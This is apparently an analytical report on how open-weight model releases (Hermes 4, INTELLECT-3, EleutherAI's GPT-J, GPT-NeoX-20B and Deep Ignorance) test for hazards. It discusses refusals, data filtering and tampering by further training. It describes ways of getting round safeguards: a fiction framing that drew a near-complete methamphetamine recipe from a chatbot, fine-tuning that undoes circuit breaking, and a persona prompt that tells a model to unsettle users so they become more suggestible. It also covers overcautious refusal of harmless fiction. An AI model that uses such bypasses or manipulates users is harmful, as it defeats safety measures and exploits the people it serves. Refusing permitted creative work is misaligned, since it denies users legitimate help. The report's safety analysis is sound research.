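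An unrelated benchmark, also named *RefusalBench* (2025), tests selective refusal in models that answer from supplied material. Its scores are not comparable with those from Nous Research's benchmark.

### Role-play and persona tests

Teknium and colleagues also compared Hermes 4's replies to a range of unusual prompts with those of other models. The prompts included a user in distress, questions about the models' own thinking, role-play, and political questions. They criticise what they call "policy rigidity", a tendency to put company rules first even when a prompt is obviously fictional. In their view, Hermes 4 stayed in character better and added fewer disclaimers.

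One prompt asked the models to play two supervillains planning to take over the United States. gpt-oss-120b treated it as a request to plan violent wrongdoing and refused in one sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised it as cartoonish fiction but still declined, and suggested other creative projects. GPT-5 offered a story about villains who take over the snack industry. DeepSeek R1 wrote a long scene that included a plot to contaminate the nation's coffee. Hermes 4 played Doctor Malevolence, who planned to melt the gold in Fort Knox and turn the Statue of Liberty into a broadcasting tower.

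None of these replies would help a real attacker. The prompt shows which models are overcautious about harmless fiction, and on that point the criticism of gpt-oss-120b seems fair. Red-teaming as the large developers practise it involves trying to get dangerous information out of a model, which nobody was doing here. Red teams do use role-play for that purpose, and a model that stays in character more readily might be easier to lead towards harmful answers, but Teknium and colleagues do not report testing this.

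Another prompt, meant to reduce flattery, told the model to play an "operator" who mocks weak ideas and strengthens the user's arguments before attacking them. It also told the model to exploit the user's uncertainty and unsettle him to make him more open to suggestion. When the user asked about the philosophical problem of the first cause, all five models adopted a harsh tone to some degree, and Hermes 4 finished by telling him to reformulate the argument or admit defeat. Teknium and colleagues present this as a success against flattery, but they do not discuss the risk that someone with worse intentions could use similar instructions to manipulate people.

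Teknium and colleagues also changed the format in which Hermes 4 receives a conversation, replacing "assistant", the usual label for the model's turn, with "me". With suitable instructions, the model then often spoke as a peer in the first person and reminded the user less often that it was an AI. Anyone running the model could make this small change in seconds, without further training. Teknium and colleagues do not report RefusalBench scores in the altered format, so it is unclear whether the change also affects refusals.

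These tests are suggestive at best. The appendix prints one reply per model for each of four prompts, and the report describes what Hermes 4 "tended" to do or "frequently" did without giving counts. The four examples omit the distressed user, the case that matters most for safety, so readers cannot compare how the models handled it.

### What the groups measure instead

Most results in the two reports are scores on standard benchmarks. Prime Intellect uses six: two years of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; GPQA Diamond; Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions in many fields; and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Teknium and colleagues test similar skills, as well as reading comprehension, emotional intelligence and creative writing.

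Some of these are indirectly relevant to biological and chemical risk. GPQA Diamond includes biology and chemistry, and a model that does badly on it is unlikely to help much with advanced laboratory work. But the questions do not test the skills a weapon-maker needs, such as fixing a failed culture, and both reports give a single score that combines biology and chemistry with physics. Neither report compares the score with a level it would consider dangerous. A low score could support an argument that a model is safe, but neither report makes that argument.

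For INTELLECT-3, the comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, Zhipu's own finished version of the same base model, is informative.

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.3 | 61.5 | 71.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 84.6 |

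INTELLECT-3 gained about eight points on programming but only about one on graduate-level science. This fits the idea that further training improves skills more than it adds specialist knowledge, though the eight-point gain on MMLU-Pro fits it less well. DeepSeek V3.2, which also has open weights, scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on programming and all three knowledge tests, so on those measures INTELLECT-3 did not improve on what people could already download.

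Prime Intellect included biology and chemistry in the training. Its science set has 29,300 problems, filtered from an existing collection covering physics, chemistry and biology. The company also trained the model on 310,000 worked examples of scientific reasoning. These are presumably ordinary academic problems, but testing the model's hazardous knowledge before and after training would have shown whether they changed it.

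The programming scores are also only loosely connected to cyber risk. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write short programs that pass automatic checks, whereas an attacker needs to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. A model that cannot write a working program will probably be a poor hacker, but a good score does not show that a model could break into anything. Neither report includes an exercise like the hidden-string test on a practice computer.

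The agent tasks that Prime Intellect used in training come closer to both cyber and autonomy risk. In the software engineering tasks, the model tries to fix a reported problem in a real GitHub project. It can run commands, edit files and take up to 200 turns, and it passes if the project's tests then give the right results. In the deep research tasks, it searches the web, opens pages and answers questions that need several steps. Finding a fault in unfamiliar code is useful for both defending and attacking software, and working through 200 turns without help is part of what an autonomy test measures.

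But Prime Intellect gives no scores for INTELLECT-3 on these agent tasks, which test the skills most relevant to autonomy. The company claims in the report's introduction that the model beats much larger ones on "reasoning and agentic benchmarks", yet the results table contains only the six benchmarks listed above, none of which requires the model to act as an agent. The report's chart of progress on the research tasks comes from a trial that the company ran with a much smaller model to check that the task set worked.

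Hermes 4 also had some agent training. In one exercise, the model had to produce a command for an outside tool, and it passed if the command exactly matched a stored example. This tests accurate formatting and is little evidence of whether the model could pursue a goal over several hours. Teknium and colleagues also thank a company for supporting their work on data from agents that use a computer's command line, but they report no separate test of command-line use.

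Scores from different reports are difficult to compare, even for the same model and test. Teknium and colleagues scored DeepSeek R1 at 83.1 on AIME 2025, while Prime Intellect scored the same version at 73.4. Their results also differ by nine points on MMLU-Pro, but nearly agree on GPQA Diamond. Nous Research ran the model on its own machines with a very long context window, whereas Prime Intellect used online services, from the model's developer where possible. The groups may also have used different prompts or extracted answers differently. If a group set a danger threshold for a benchmark, a difference of this size could decide whether the model fell above or below it.

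### What the groups disclose

Nous Research has published all the samples that its models generated in the Hermes 4 evaluations. Benchmark programs can make mistakes when they extract the answer from a long reply. In June 2025, Teknium and colleagues found that a popular evaluation tool's grades differed from GPT-4o's on 7.3% of GPQA questions. Their own software records which part of each reply it took as the answer and how it scored it, so readers can check individual cases. Nous Research also published the replies and scores for Hermes 4.3, along with the centrally trained version of the model, so researchers can compare the results of the two training methods.

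The Hermes 4 report also describes how Nous Research made about five million training examples. For one large batch, a program takes a web page, turns it into another kind of text, such as a rap song, and invents a task from the result. One model answers the task, and a different model judges the answer and sends it back for another attempt if necessary. The report includes the prompts for some of these steps, the training settings and the benchmark sampling settings. Nous Research had already released the complete Hermes 3 dataset and reused much of it for Hermes 4.

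Teknium and colleagues are open about what went wrong. Their early attempt to stop the smallest model from reasoning for too long cut its score on AIME 2024 by about 20 points. In a control experiment, the programming score rose by more than 17 points for no obvious reason, and they suspect a bug in the software they used for the first stage of training. They also left stray code in a Hermes 4 reply printed as an example of its political analysis. Sam Paech, who created the tests of emotional intelligence and creative writing, independently checked the largest model's results on them. The report includes no equivalent outside check for hazards.

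Prime Intellect has released even more. It says it has published the model, the training software and all the task sets it used for generating data, training and evaluation. The report lists nine sources of worked examples and their sizes, which total about 220 billion tokens. Most are public datasets from other groups, and DeepSeek R1 wrote much of the reasoning in them. The company also reports how it divided its processors between training and generating answers, which settings it used, and which learning algorithm collapsed in early trials.

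The report describes how Prime Intellect ran the programs INTELLECT-3 wrote during training in thousands of isolated environments, with a barrier between each program and the host machine. The company could also limit the programs' network access. This is sensible security for running untrusted code, and a hazard test would need something similar. But the report does not state whether the model ever tried to escape these environments, which Anthropic measured in its sandbox test.

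This openness makes it easier for outsiders to run the missing tests. SecureBio needed OpenAI's permission to examine GPT-6.2 Astra, but anyone with enough computing power can test Hermes 4 or INTELLECT-3, remove the remaining refusals, and compare the result with the base model. They can also search the public training data for sensitive material. Prime Intellect's software can run benchmarks automatically during training, so the company could add a proxy benchmark to its existing set with relatively little new infrastructure.

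Publishing everything would be less appropriate for the hazard tests, because correct answers to questions about making a pathogen could be dangerous. The groups would have to publish scores and a description of the method, and keep at least some of the replies private, as the large developers do. This would be a change for Nous Research, which has made a point of releasing the full text of its evaluations.

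The openness also helps people modify the models. Prime Intellect hopes independent researchers and small companies will use its software to train their own agents, but the same tools could train a model on harmful tasks. Outside testers can measure that risk, but they usually get the weights at the same time as everyone else, which is too late for the kind of fix OpenAI made after SecureBio's warning.

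## What EleutherAI and other open groups report

EleutherAI's early model cards, starting in 2021, contain general warnings but no hazard tests. In August 2025, EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford published Deep Ignorance, a set of models trained to test whether a developer can keep dangerous biology out of a model by leaving it out of the training text. The project includes a biological proxy benchmark and a tampering evaluation. Nous Research reported neither for Hermes 4, nor did Prime Intellect for INTELLECT-3.

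### The early cards

EleutherAI's main early releases were GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 2021), GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion parameters, February 2022), and Pythia, a family of 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters that reached its current form in early 2023. EleutherAI trained all of them on the Pile.

In its card for *GPT-J 6B*, the oldest model, EleutherAI warns that the model may produce harmful or offensive text and that nobody should rely on it for accurate facts. It recommends that a person check or filter the output before publishing it. It lists deployment without further training, supervision or moderation as out of scope, and asks readers to evaluate the risks of their own use. The reported results come from four general benchmarks, one on predicting the last word of a passage and three on common sense.

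Some of these warnings came late. EleutherAI updated the section on use in GPT-J's card in March 2023, nearly two years after the release. The passage on out-of-scope uses, a later addition to the card, compares GPT-J with ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2021. EleutherAI (2022) planned to open the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B for download on 9 February 2022, but created the model's Hugging Face card exactly a year later. Until then, users could read a technical paper from April 2022, but not the card's advice on use.

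EleutherAI writes in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that it developed the model mainly for research and that others may adapt it for deployment, but it tells anyone who builds on the model to do their own risk and bias assessment. It gives the same instruction in *pythia-12b*. This leaves much of the assessment to users, which is reasonable for a company building a chatbot, but someone who wants to misuse the model will ignore the instruction. Labeling a model as intended for research also doesn't limit its use to researchers. Hugging Face counted nearly 880,000 downloads of GPT-NeoX-20B in one month, although automated systems probably account for many of them.

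None of the three cards reports biological, cyber or autonomy tests, red-teaming, misuse analysis, tampering evaluations or refusal tests. A refusal test would have shown little, because EleutherAI had not trained the models to refuse anything.

The absence of biological tests is understandable. WMDP-Bio, now the usual proxy benchmark for hazardous biology, became public only in March 2024, and the models were weak. On a public leaderboard, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is the same as guessing. The format may have confused the model, but the model would probably have been little help to a weapon-maker. If EleutherAI had explained this in a sentence or two, that would have counted as a simple misuse analysis.

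EleutherAI argued that publishing GPT-NeoX-20B was worth the risk. In the technical paper, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) called open access critical to research on AI safety and on what happens inside models. They pointed out that researchers cannot study many interesting abilities in small models, because these abilities appear only above a certain size. They also thought that keeping weights private did too little to prevent misuse and mainly shut out researchers outside a handful of organisations. In a statement published by CoreWeave, which supplied the GPUs, EleutherAI's Connor Leahy named spam, fake grassroots campaigns and chatbot addiction as harms that such models could already cause, but judged that the benefit to safety research outweighed them. The statement gives no estimate of how much GPT-NeoX-20B would add to any of these harms.

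Deep Ignorance provides some evidence for the benefit Leahy had in mind. Its models have the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and EleutherAI trained them with the software it had written for GPT-NeoX.

### Why the project chose biology

EleutherAI started the Deep Ignorance project because downloaders can easily remove a model's refusals. In its project summary, *Deep Ignorance*, the group argues that even a model that has lost all its safeguards is unlikely to help if it never learned the dangerous material.

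The team chose biology partly because biological weapons are a commonly cited threat and because WMDP-Bio already existed. The benchmark has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on knowledge needed before attempting anything dangerous. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain this knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep. Because the material is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, EleutherAI could publish its methods and scores in detail. Some large developers also report filtering their training data, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, but EleutherAI found none that described the method, the amount removed or the effect on the model's capabilities.

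### How the filter works

The filter has to sort more than 400 million documents, so the first stage is a simple word search. The team ran about 15,000 of the hazardous-proxy papers through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then used the model again to check each term's relevance to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology, leaving a blocklist of 6,178. Any document containing at least two of them fails the first stage, and about 90% of documents pass.

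On a test set that included ordinary web pages, this search found 98% of the hazardous-proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged in that category. Some of its terms, such as "bioinformatics", are very broad.

The second stage therefore reviews the flagged documents with ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained to recognise hazardous-proxy text. Trained on scientific papers alone, it would have recognised the subject only in journal prose, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The team also added to the training data about 75,000 web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled. The team set the classifier to remove a document even on very weak evidence that it was hazardous-proxy text.

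Training had two phases, the first on 500 billion tokens of general web text and the second on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked instructions. EleutherAI's "strong" filter uses the blocklist alone in both phases, and removed 8.4% of the documents in the first and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter uses the blocklist alone in the first phase but adds the classifier in the second, where it removed about 5%.

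Filtering took little computation compared with training. The weak filter took 0.61% as much computation as training a model, and using both stages on all the text would take 0.83%. These figures exclude the word search, which ran on ordinary processors at trivial cost, and the staff time spent building the filter. The whole experiment was much more expensive because the team trained several models from scratch. Each took 128 high-end GPUs about five days, and the computing contract for all the pretraining was $476,000.

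A group that already pretrains its own models could add such a filter with few extra resources. Nous Research and Prime Intellect could filter only the text they added to derivative models such as Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3.

### What the suite contains

Deep Ignorance has 18 models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One is the unfiltered baseline, and the others use different filters or add other safeguards. The team used the same training settings throughout, so it can attribute differences in biological knowledge to the filters more confidently than if it had compared unrelated models.

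EleutherAI built this suite for research and does not intend the models for deployment. In the card for the baseline, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, it explains that the models have had no further training as assistants, do not follow users' instructions and often fall into repetition. It also acknowledges that they are less capable than other open models of their size. Hugging Face counted 225 downloads of the baseline in a month, a tiny fraction of the figure for GPT-NeoX-20B. The project shows that a non-profit with outside partners can run these tests, but not what would happen if a group filtered a competitive assistant.

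### Measuring what the models know

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three strong models got 50% to 55% right when shown only the answer options, without the questions.

The team made two harder versions of the benchmark. For the first, it removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing them, leaving 868. For the second, it stopped showing the model the options together. Instead, it measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because some, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, make no sense in that format. A small group that ran the original benchmark would probably overestimate its model's knowledge.

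The table gives scores on both versions and the average of four general benchmarks. Guessing would give about 25% on either biology test. Circuit breaking is a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. It trains the model's internal processing to break down when the model starts to deal with a forbidden subject. The stronger form also trains the model against deliberate disturbances of its internal states.

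| Model | Biology, options shown together | Biology, answers judged singly | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.49 | 29.09 | 54.11 |
| Unfiltered, with stronger circuit breaking | 27.42 | 24.44 | 56.43 |
| Weak filter, with stronger circuit breaking | 29.95 | 23.88 | 58.00 |

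EleutherAI says its best filters brought the model close to chance. This fits the results when each answer was judged separately, but when the options were shown together, the weak filter only halved the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, from 18 points to 9. The filtered models may have kept some knowledge, or they may have found clues that the team had not removed from the options.

Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing practice at exam questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 exam-style documents. Both gained about two points on the biology test and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model's lower score seems to reflect missing biology knowledge.

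The filters did little harm to general ability. The weak filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam, by 0.1 points, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on one text comprehension benchmark. Scores on that benchmark also changed a great deal between the two phases of training, so the gain is probably not a benefit of filtering.

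Before tampering, circuit breaking matched or beat the filters on most of these scores. A developer who ran only this test might reasonably have chosen circuit breaking, which does not require training a model from scratch.

### Attacks by further training

The ranking changed once the team attacked the models as a determined downloader might. It trained them further on the labelled hazardous-proxy papers, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 305 million tokens. The biology scores of the models that relied on circuit breaking quickly returned to the unfiltered level. The filtered models learned some biology but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's original score.

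Deep Ignorance was a large improvement by the standard of earlier work, in which safeguards added after pretraining had typically held for no more than a few dozen attack steps. The longest attack in the earlier studies it compared ran for 3,000 steps.

The attack still took little compute, about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, compared with more than 15,000 to train one of the models. The team concedes that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. It thinks the main obstacle would be getting good training data, because WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their papers and questions, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect. But that sum includes the cost of writing exam questions, which an attacker would not need. EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists tampering, and hopes this will be enough against people who lack data.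 It doesn't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good material.

Harmless retraining can also undo a safeguard. When the team trained the models further on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content, circuit breaking failed again, while the filtered models' scores did not rise. Community groups and small companies often retrain each other's models for harmless purposes, so this may matter as much in practice as the deliberate attack.

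The team also tried to make the true facts harder to learn by rewriting the hazardous-proxy papers with false information and training filtered models on the false versions. This gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised the biology scores. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

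The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. To measure this, the team took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous-proxy papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question for each that an expert could answer unaided but a layperson could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

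Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model whenever the model works on the subject, wherever the information comes from. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, at least until someone tampers with the model. No combination withstood an attack that first trained the model further and then supplied the abstracts.

In 2025 the team argued against worrying too much about hazardous text that a search tool can find, because a person could read it directly and the model would add little. By autumn 2026, one of the project's researchers had changed their mind. They thought this argument applied to chatbots but no longer held for agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work. The researcher could already program, yet AI agents that automated their experiments still helped them enormously. They now regarded filtering alone as insufficient for open-weight models,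 worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution, and wished the paper had stressed filtering's failure more.

This change of mind affects how much a developer can learn from a proxy benchmark. WMDP-Bio measures what a model remembers, whereas an agent with web access needs to find, understand and combine documents. OpenAI's tampering study of gpt-oss came closer to testing that threat, because the altered model could browse the web during the biology tasks.

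### Later evidence

Anthropic later reported broadly similar results from its filtering experiments. OpenAI's results were discouraging, and the difference is hard to explain without more detail about what each company removed. Two newer lines of work bear on whether filtering would still work in larger models or under longer attacks.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, which found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. That is encouraging, but those models were smaller than Deep Ignorance's and far smaller than current flagship releases. Readers of the Deep Ignorance announcement raised the opposite worry, that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing facts from general chemistry and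 biology. The question remains open for the most capable models, which matter most.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen the filter by mixing ordinary pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With models of 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting unseen medical papers. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved with model size. Medical knowledge is a convenient test subject, but it is far broader than knowledge about weapons, and most users would want a model to have it. The method would need the same test on hazardous-proxy papers before a developer could rely on it to suppress weapons knowledge.

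*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, also raises a political objection to data filtering, arguing that anyone can use it to suppress information selectively. Filtering a public dataset could also affect models whose developers never learn what is missing. Deep Ignorance disclosed details of its filter, including the size of its blocklist and the share of text it removed, but withheld the filtered training text as a precaution. Groups such as Nous Research, which object to developers deciding what users may ask, would probably object more strongly to developers deciding what information a model can learn from.

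### Filters in open biology models

Some open groups already filter the training data for DNA and protein models. Evo 2, a DNA model led by the non-profit Arc Institute, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. These filters address a more direct hazard than exam knowledge, since a model trained on dangerous viruses might help someone design one.

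The developers' decision to filter does not show that the filters work after tampering. Researchers have improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by training it further on the excluded genomes. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is hard to tell how much the filter helped. Deep Ignorance avoided this problem by also training an unfiltered version for comparison, which doubles the cost for a group that would otherwise train one model.

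*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes BioRiskEval, a set of tests for such models. Some of these tests measure how much computing an attacker needs to recover, by further training, knowledge that was excluded from the training data. Others check whether that knowledge is already present inside the model despite the exclusion. The paper concludes that excluding data is a limited safeguard. These tests suit small groups better than an uplift trial because they need no volunteers or laboratory, but they need specialists who know which viral functions are worrying.

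### The releases compared

The table applies the eight questions to the community releases described so far, with gpt-oss-120b and the Claude Opus 5.5 system card for reference. "None" means the publisher reports none in the documents named. The table leaves out many open releases, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, the Swiss Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, so it does not show how common each practice is among community groups.

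| Documents | 1. Biological or chemical | 2. Cyber | 3. Autonomy | 4. Red-teaming | 5. Misuse analysis | 6. Refusal | 7. Tampering | 8. Base model's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J card | None | None | None | None | None | None | None | Does not apply |
| GPT-NeoX-20B card | None | None | None | None | None in card; paper argues for release | None | None | Does not apply |
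| Pythia card | None | None | None | None | None | None | None | Does not apply |
| Deep Ignorance card, summary and paper | Yes; proxy benchmark | None | None | Yes; automated attacks | Brief risk statement | None; not trained to refuse | Yes; biology only | Does not apply |
| Hermes 4 report | None | None | None | None | None | Yes; rewards answering in most categories | None | None |
| INTELLECT-3 report, main text | None | None | None | None | None | None | None | None |
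| gpt-oss-120b card and tampering study | Yes | Yes | Yes; unaltered model only | Yes; malicious fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes; biology and cyber | Does not apply |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearest counterpart: version with reduced safety training | Does not apply |

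## The case that community releases need no hazard testing of their own

Nous Research and EleutherAI have written much more about why they publish their models than about why they leave out hazard tests. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives a reason for not training a model to refuse, but none for not measuring what it can do. The main texts of the Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3 reports don't explain the missing tests, and neither do EleutherAI's early model cards.

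The case against testing therefore has to draw on five arguments that the groups made for other purposes, mostly against refusals, licences and secret weights. Some apply to testing much better than others.

### Users are responsible for what they do

Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, an essay from the months before the US election of November 2024, compares AI to a hammer, which can build a house or kill a person. The company argues that the tool is neutral, so the blame belongs to whoever uses it. In the Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues argue that a language model has very little agency of its own and that people supply the rest by building systems around it. They conclude that guardrails belong in those systems, because guardrails inside the model close off lines of thought in advance. "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," they write. They therefore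 removed refusals from the training data and trained the model to follow instructions exactly.

The other premise is that a developer who decides what people may ask is a censor. Nous Research complains in *Freedom at the Frontier* that closed models "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". Its chief executive, Jeffrey Quesnelle, wants users to choose a model's values and personality, according to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, a machine-written and human-reviewed summary of a podcast interview. They would do this mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

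*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a more moderate version of the same point. The developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, even though people increasingly rely on such models for information. Open weights let others decide differently, which the paper counts as a benefit. Two of its 25 authors were at EleutherAI.

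Tommy Shaughnessy, a venture capitalist who has invested in Nous Research, called guardrails "annoying as hell" in a widely quoted defence of Hermes 4. VentureBeat attributed that belief to Nous Research, but Shaughnessy may not speak for the company.

Nous Research is less neutral in practice than the slogan. RefusalBench gives credit for refusing in three categories, so the company evidently thinks some refusals are right. According to the *Nous Blog*, it also retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories. The same before-and-after comparison would work for hazardous biology.

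Nous Research has also tried putting guardrails in the system around the model. At the launch of its chatbot, Nous Chat, a reporter found that the bot resisted requests for help making methamphetamine, but then got something close to a full recipe by asking for a scene in a novel. In VentureBeat's *Unrestricted AI group Nous Research launches first chatbot with guardrails*, Shivani Mitra of Nous Research explains that the system prompt contained "common sense warnings rather than hard-stop rails".

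This argument applies to refusals but hardly at all to testing. A group can reject refusals completely and still publish its model's scores on a biology benchmark, because publishing scores doesn't restrict what users can ask. If anything, the argument supports testing, because the people expected to build guardrails need to know what the model can do. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers of open models state which safety practices they have carried out and which they are leaving to others.

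### The base model is already public

Anyone can already download Llama 3.1, the base of the larger Hermes 4 models, and remove its refusals. On this argument, Hermes 4 gives an attacker nothing new, so testing it would only measure a hazard that Meta had already released.

Both groups have made broader versions of the claim. Nous Research argues that search engines, books and existing AI already provide information about biological weapons, and that language models will no more create bioterrorists than celebrity cookbooks have created top chefs. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* estimates that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. InfoQ (2021) credits this defence to EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy. The group reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing power could build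 such a model, so could any well-funded abuser. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy similarly predicted that the trend would continue whether or not EleutherAI released anything.

Kapoor and colleagues provide the most careful method for assessing such claims. They measure marginal risk against closed models or older technology, such as web search. Their framework, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

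1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

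"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its steps for assessing misuse risk to seven earlier studies, on subjects including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and finds the analysis incomplete in six. It cautions that an incomplete study may still be right. It also cites two 2024 studies that found language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack, though both tested models much weaker than today's.

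The framework does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models can run on a phone and people had already adapted them to depict specific victims. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same ones. In making this second judgment, they also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024, but GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws is a good reason to revisit them.

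Kapoor and colleagues compare open models in general with closed models and older tools. It seems fair to extend their framework to a derivative model by using the public base model as the baseline. The argument then holds only if further training added no significant hazardous ability and the finished model saves an abuser little work compared with adapting the base model. The Hermes 4 report offers some support for the first condition, because its 14-billion-parameter model scored below Alibaba's own Qwen3 14B on most of the benchmarks run in reasoning mode, but none of those benchmarks measures hazards.

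This argument does bear on testing, and is probably the strongest of the five for models like Hermes 4. The best reply is that "no marginal risk" is an empirical claim, which a group could check by running the same hazard test on the base model and the derivative. The argument is harder to make for a model pretrained from scratch, such as INTELLECT-1, because the group would have to choose another public model of similar ability as the baseline.

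Even a convincing result would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

### Stronger models would show the hazard first

Community groups have far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, and their models usually trail the strongest ones. If dangerous abilities appear as models become more capable in general, the largest developers should encounter them first. Community groups could then rely on the larger developers' tests.

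EleutherAI reasoned this way about GPT-3. The model already existed and no catastrophe had followed, so the group was confident that models of that scale were "not world-endingly dangerous". It saw an opportunity to do safety research before more dangerous models arrived. But it said it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (thousands of times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might be able to do.

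The argument worked well in 2021 because the leading model seemed fairly harmless. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were treating their leading models as dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Trailing such models is reassuring only if the gap is large. A community model that reaches the same level a year or two later will lack the filters and monitoring that the large companies rely on. Small groups therefore get an early warning of hazards that appear first in closed models, but it is useful only if someone checks whether the open models have caught up.

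The groups' own statements make this argument harder to defend. Teknium and colleagues call the Hermes 4 models "comparable to frontier systems", meaning the most capable ones. Nous Research may have meant this mainly as marketing, but a group that describes its model as near the frontier can't also say the model is too far behind to need hazard testing. EleutherAI has become more cautious, writing in its 2025 announcement of Deep Ignorance that safeguards become more important as open-weight models approach the frontier.

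General ability may also be a poor guide to what specialist models can do. A DNA model such as Evo 2 can lead its narrow field while having no ability in most others, so testing a large chatbot would reveal little about it.

This argument applies only to testing, not to refusals. Its best use is to justify a shorter test. A group could run one proxy benchmark and stop there if its model scores well below a stronger model that someone has already examined.

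### Publishing everything lets anyone test

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, whereas a closed developer decides who may examine its model. On this view, publishing the weights is itself a safety practice, and the testers will be a larger and more independent group than any one developer could hire.

One of EleutherAI's main reasons for its early releases, including GPT-NeoX-20B, was to let researchers with little money do safety research on large models. In a statement on the website of US Senator Chuck Schumer, EleutherAI's Stella Biderman recalled that its founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the technology's capabilities, limitations and biases. One of the aims EleutherAI still lists on its website is to make sure that more than a handful of companies can study such models.

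Nous Research makes the case more combatively, writing that "Open source doesn't ask for your trust". The company argues that without access to weights, two or three corporations decide how much progress anyone makes on safety. It claims that Linux developers fix flaws more than 50% faster on average than their closed-source peers. It also doubts that secrecy works, citing the leak of Mistral's closed model Miqu 70B and the hack of OpenAI's internal messaging system.

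The comparison with Linux stops holding once someone finds a flaw. Linux developers can send out a corrected version, and users have every reason to install it. A group that discovers a dangerous ability in its published model can release a safer one, but an attacker will keep the old copy. Outside testing can therefore replace the developer's own only if capable people do it early enough to affect the release or to help others prepare. Kapoor and colleagues note of openness in general that available weights make outside evaluations possible but do not guarantee them. They add that some research also needs the training data, which many open developers do not publish.

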